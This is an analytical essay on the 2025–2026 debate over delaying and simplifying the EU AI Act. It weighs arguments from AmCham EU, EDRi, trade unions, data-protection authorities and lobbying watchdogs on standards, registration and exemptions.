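On 9 July 2025, six days after AmCham EU and the 46 European business leaders made their requests, 43 organisations and nine individuals asked the Commission to leave the AI Act unchanged. The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (EDRi, 2025) was signed by Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, among others. The signatories did not oppose efforts to make EU digital laws more coherent, but objected to reopening a law that had barely started to apply, without "credible evidence" that this was necessary. They wanted a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change.

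### What the critics feared losing

Simon argued in *The Digital Omnibus*, written for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), that a delay would expose people to errors, bias and discrimination for longer in areas such as hospitals, hiring, welfare, border control and the courts. For example, when an employer uses a tool to screen job applications, the high-risk rules require the provider to check the tool's training data for bias and design it so that a human can oversee it. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. The delay postpones these requirements until December 2027.

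During the delay, applicants can still rely on the GDPR and anti-discrimination law, and the AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before suing over it, while the high-risk duties require providers to check for bias before they sell the tool.

Simon's warning about deepfakes is less convincing. The example is an unlabelled fake video of a political candidate, released the weekend before an election. The Commission's grace period did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes, and someone trying to swing an election is unlikely to add a label anyway. Such a video could still be harder to detect without machine-readable marks.

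By 2026 the groups were at least as worried about the precedent. In April, 41 organisations and experts used EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) to call on lawmakers to reject the bill. After the May agreement, EDRi, Amnesty International and seven other organisations asked Parliament and the governments to vote it down. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), their joint paper, argues that if companies can get a law reopened before it applies, putting it into practice becomes a second round of lawmaking. The paper describes a pattern in which companies call safeguards a burden, ask for "targeted" simplification, and then push for delays, less transparency and exemptions for particular sectors.

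AmCham EU's requests fit this description fairly well, from the "targeted changes" of March 2026 to the Annex I move. But a company that sincerely thought the Act was badly drafted would probably ask for similar things. Meta's position is better evidence for the critics, because the company openly wanted a pause so that lawmakers could review the whole Act.

EDRi and its partners were surprisingly close to industry on the new ban on AI "nudification" tools. They worried that the ban was too broad, and did not want developers of general-purpose systems to be liable just because somebody could misuse those systems.

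### The trade unions and machinery

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

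Under the original Act, the maker of that braking system would have had duties on data, cybersecurity and quality management. The machinery rules have no equivalent AI-specific duties yet, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards describe how to meet legal duties and cannot create them.

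The gap is smaller than it sounds, because the AI Act's duties for machinery had not started either. They were due in August 2027, and the delay would have moved them to August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. If the Commission meets its deadline, workers will wait no longer than they would have with the delay alone. The danger is that the Commission will be late or write weaker rules.

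EDRi and its partners pointed out that machinery law deals with physical safety, but AI in machines can also monitor workers, set their pace and allocate their tasks. Applying the high-risk rules on time might not solve this problem. Annex III may still cover some of these systems, since it includes AI that employers use to allocate tasks or monitor performance.

### Did missing standards force the delay?

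AmCham EU argued that companies could not adapt in time without the standards. Much of what companies needed was late. The Commission originally asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by 30 April 2025, but they did not. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed that date. The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

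The standards were incomplete in the autumn of 2026. CEN and CENELEC were still working on them at the start of September, according to legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo's Verfassungsblog essay *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). On 19 October the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had listed EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* ("The European Union publishes the first harmonised standard"). Once a standard is listed, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The listing came 11 weeks after the Annex III duties were originally due to start and almost 18 months after the standards bodies' first deadline.

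EN 18286 covers only quality management. A company that follows it still has to show by other means that it meets requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight.

AmCham EU was right that the standards would not be ready, but that may not have made a delay necessary. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the law can apply without standards, which are voluntary. It does need authorities to enforce it, so Caroli sees the member states' lateness in designating them as the more substantial problem. This argument is strong for most Annex III systems, whose providers can assess themselves without standards, but weaker for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, where missing standards can force a company to use a notified body.

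The signatories of the July 2025 letter went further and said that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards. Companies do take part in writing them, so this is possible, but the signatories gave no breakdown of who held up which standard. Industry also can't be blamed for governments that failed to name their authorities. On 27 November 2026 European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Records showing when each draft stalled and who had objected would do much to settle who was to blame.

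The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, accepted that some of the reasons for the delay "might be deemed at least partially objective", but asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as those on transparency.

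An employer does not need a technical standard to tell its staff that it is using a high-risk system. If missing standards were the only reason for the delay, lawmakers could have let duties like this one start in August 2026. Instead, they postponed these duties along with the technical requirements. AmCham EU had not suggested separating the two either.

### Systems sold before the new dates

The delay will affect some systems long after December 2027, because Article 111 exempts those already on the market until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers both the provider and the organisations that use the system.

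Suppose that three companies each launch a hiring tool and don't change its design afterwards:

| Launch date | Under the original Act | After the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| November 2027 | Must comply from launch | Exempt |
| January 2028 | Must comply from launch | Must comply from launch |

The 16-month delay could permanently exempt a company that launches a high-risk system in November 2027, but not a competitor that launches two months later. EDRi and its partners therefore warned that providers have an incentive to put systems on the market before the deadline. The EDPB and EDPS also noted that more systems would escape the rules, and recalled that they had objected to the exemption as early as 2021.

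How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant design change. Companies update software all the time, so a strict reading would bring many older systems under the rules quickly, while a loose one would leave them out for years. Some customers may also insist on a compliant system. A rush of launches in the autumn of 2027 would suggest the critics were right about the incentive.

Most of Simon's examples from welfare, border control and the courts involve systems for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer's hiring tool has no such deadline.

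### Registration: paperwork or protection?

AmCham EU presented simplification as a way to remove duplicated or premature requirements. The European Parliament described the final changes as helping companies while keeping the Act's main provisions. Critics replied that some of the "paperwork" was itself a safeguard. The registration exemption is the clearest test of this claim because the Commission estimated what it would save.

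A company that sells software for putting job applications into a standard format might conclude under Article 6(3) that the software is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to drop the requirement to register such systems in the public database and rely on the company's internal documents, which authorities could request.

The case for the change is reasonable, because it seems odd to register a system that really isn't high-risk in a database of high-risk systems. But authorities can only request documents from a company if they know it has claimed the exemption.

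The EDPB and EDPS opposed the change, arguing that registration informs the public and lets organisations check a system before they use it. They said that without it, providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". They also cited the Commission's estimate that the change would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. By comparison, the Commission expected the high-risk delay to save businesses at least €68 million.

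The European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators*, an open letter with 59 other signatories, explains that the €100 estimate for registration covers at most 2.5 hours of entering information the provider already has. The estimate may be slightly low if companies ask lawyers to check a public entry. Companies still have to assess the system, which is harder, whether or not they register it.

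The signatories also argued that careful providers would lose out to competitors that exempted themselves too readily. They added that authorities could not compare exemptions across countries, so nobody would notice if providers claimed 3,000 in one country and six in another.

The critics had the better argument on this point. The database entry cost very little and served a purpose that the internal documents could not. AmCham EU and its co-signatories still asked for the exemption in April, three months after the EDPB and EDPS published their objections.

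Lawmakers kept registration but shortened the entry. According to EDRi and its partners, providers no longer have to publish the countries where they sell the system or their reasons for considering it not high-risk. So the public can see who claimed an exemption but not why, and can't compare countries from the entries alone. These two items can't have taken much of the 2.5 hours. Authorities could check a sample of the claims to find out how much the shorter entry matters. Finding many wrong claims would be a strong reason to restore the full entry.

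The conclusion about registration does not apply to every simplification. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed EU-level sandboxes and a single contact point for requests to companies. EDRi and its partners accepted that an organisation could reuse parts of a data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, as long as the data protection assessment covered the same issues. Both groups opposed weakening the duty to train staff in AI, but the trade-off there is harder to judge because the Commission expected a far larger saving than from the registration change.

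### Did lobbying write the proposal?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* in January 2026. The study compares the Commission's proposals in both omnibus files with position papers from technology companies and their associations, quoting the proposed legal text beside similar requests from industry. It finds that the proposals closely mirror what large technology companies wanted, but it does not name AmCham EU.

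Some of the matches on the AI Act are closer than others:

| Request quoted in the study | Commission's proposal | Match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIGITALEUROPE: start the high-risk duties at least 12 months after the standards | Start them 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with longstop dates | Partial |
| Meta: pause the AI Act | Delay the high-risk duties and, for existing systems, the marking duty | Loose |
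| DIGITALEUROPE: abolish registration of AI systems | Exempt only systems that the provider judges not to be high-risk | Partial |
| DOT Europe: no registration if the provider can justify that its system is not high-risk | The same exemption | Close |
| Google: let companies use sensitive data against bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models | Permission for all AI systems and models, with safeguards | Close |

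The same method would have produced matches for AmCham EU too. Its July 2025 request for a delay was almost the same as DIGITALEUROPE's. AmCham EU had also wanted a looser test for using sensitive data to counter bias, "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary", and the Commission's draft contained it. Lawmakers restored "strictly" after the EDPB and EDPS asked them to.

Matching texts do not prove influence, though. The standards were late, so the Commission could have decided on a delay without any lobbying. Several associations also asked for similar things, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked for requests that the Commission had adopted but did not count those it had ignored, such as Meta's request for a pause for general-purpose models and AmCham EU's request for an exemption for commercial research. The same method could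 credit civil society with the final law's rule on registration, since it had campaigned to keep that duty.

There is better evidence that companies had a say in the draft. Jean Monnet Saar, an EU law project at Saarland University, notes that the Commission based its amendments on specific problems with the Act that it had identified in workshops with stakeholders. EDRi and its partners complained that the Commission relied heavily on such "reality check" discussions with industry and made no proper use of the Advisory Forum, the body through which the AI Act gives civil society and business a formal voice. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Forum did not hold its second meeting until 16 November 2026, almost four months after the new law entered into force.

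Two of the critics, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, also describe a campaign for the delay that the Trump administration backed. They put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. Their account shows how hard companies and the US government pushed, but not which argument, if any, changed the Commission's mind.

The Commission ruled out a pause on 4 July 2025 and proposed a delay on 19 November. Its internal drafts and meeting notes from those four and a half months would be the best evidence of what changed. Notes mainly about slow progress on the standards would strengthen AmCham EU's explanation, while whole passages taken from lobby papers would strengthen the critics' explanation.

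### Critics who wanted a deeper reform

Unlike critics who thought the omnibus went too far, Raposo, writing on Verfassungsblog, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". A provider that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack that standard when the new deadline arrives.

Raposo's larger complaint is about the Act's design. The same standards are supposed to work in healthcare, policing and education, but one that suits hospitals may be nearly useless for the police. The omnibus lets a single notified body assess a product under several EU laws, but this helps little while qualified bodies are scarce. Raposo also doubts that companies will volunteer for sandboxes, where they can avoid fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. Lawmakers gave member states another year, until August 2027, to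 set up a sandbox.

These problems are real, but the delay was somewhat more useful than Raposo suggests. The quality-management standard appeared seven weeks after the essay, and companies now have more than a year to apply it before the Annex III duties start. Without the delay, they would have had to comply before the standard was listed.

EDRi and its partners agree with Raposo that later dates alone do not give companies legal certainty. As a remedy, the groups wanted timely guidance and better-funded authorities for the Act as it stood, while Raposo wanted lawmakers to fix the rules.
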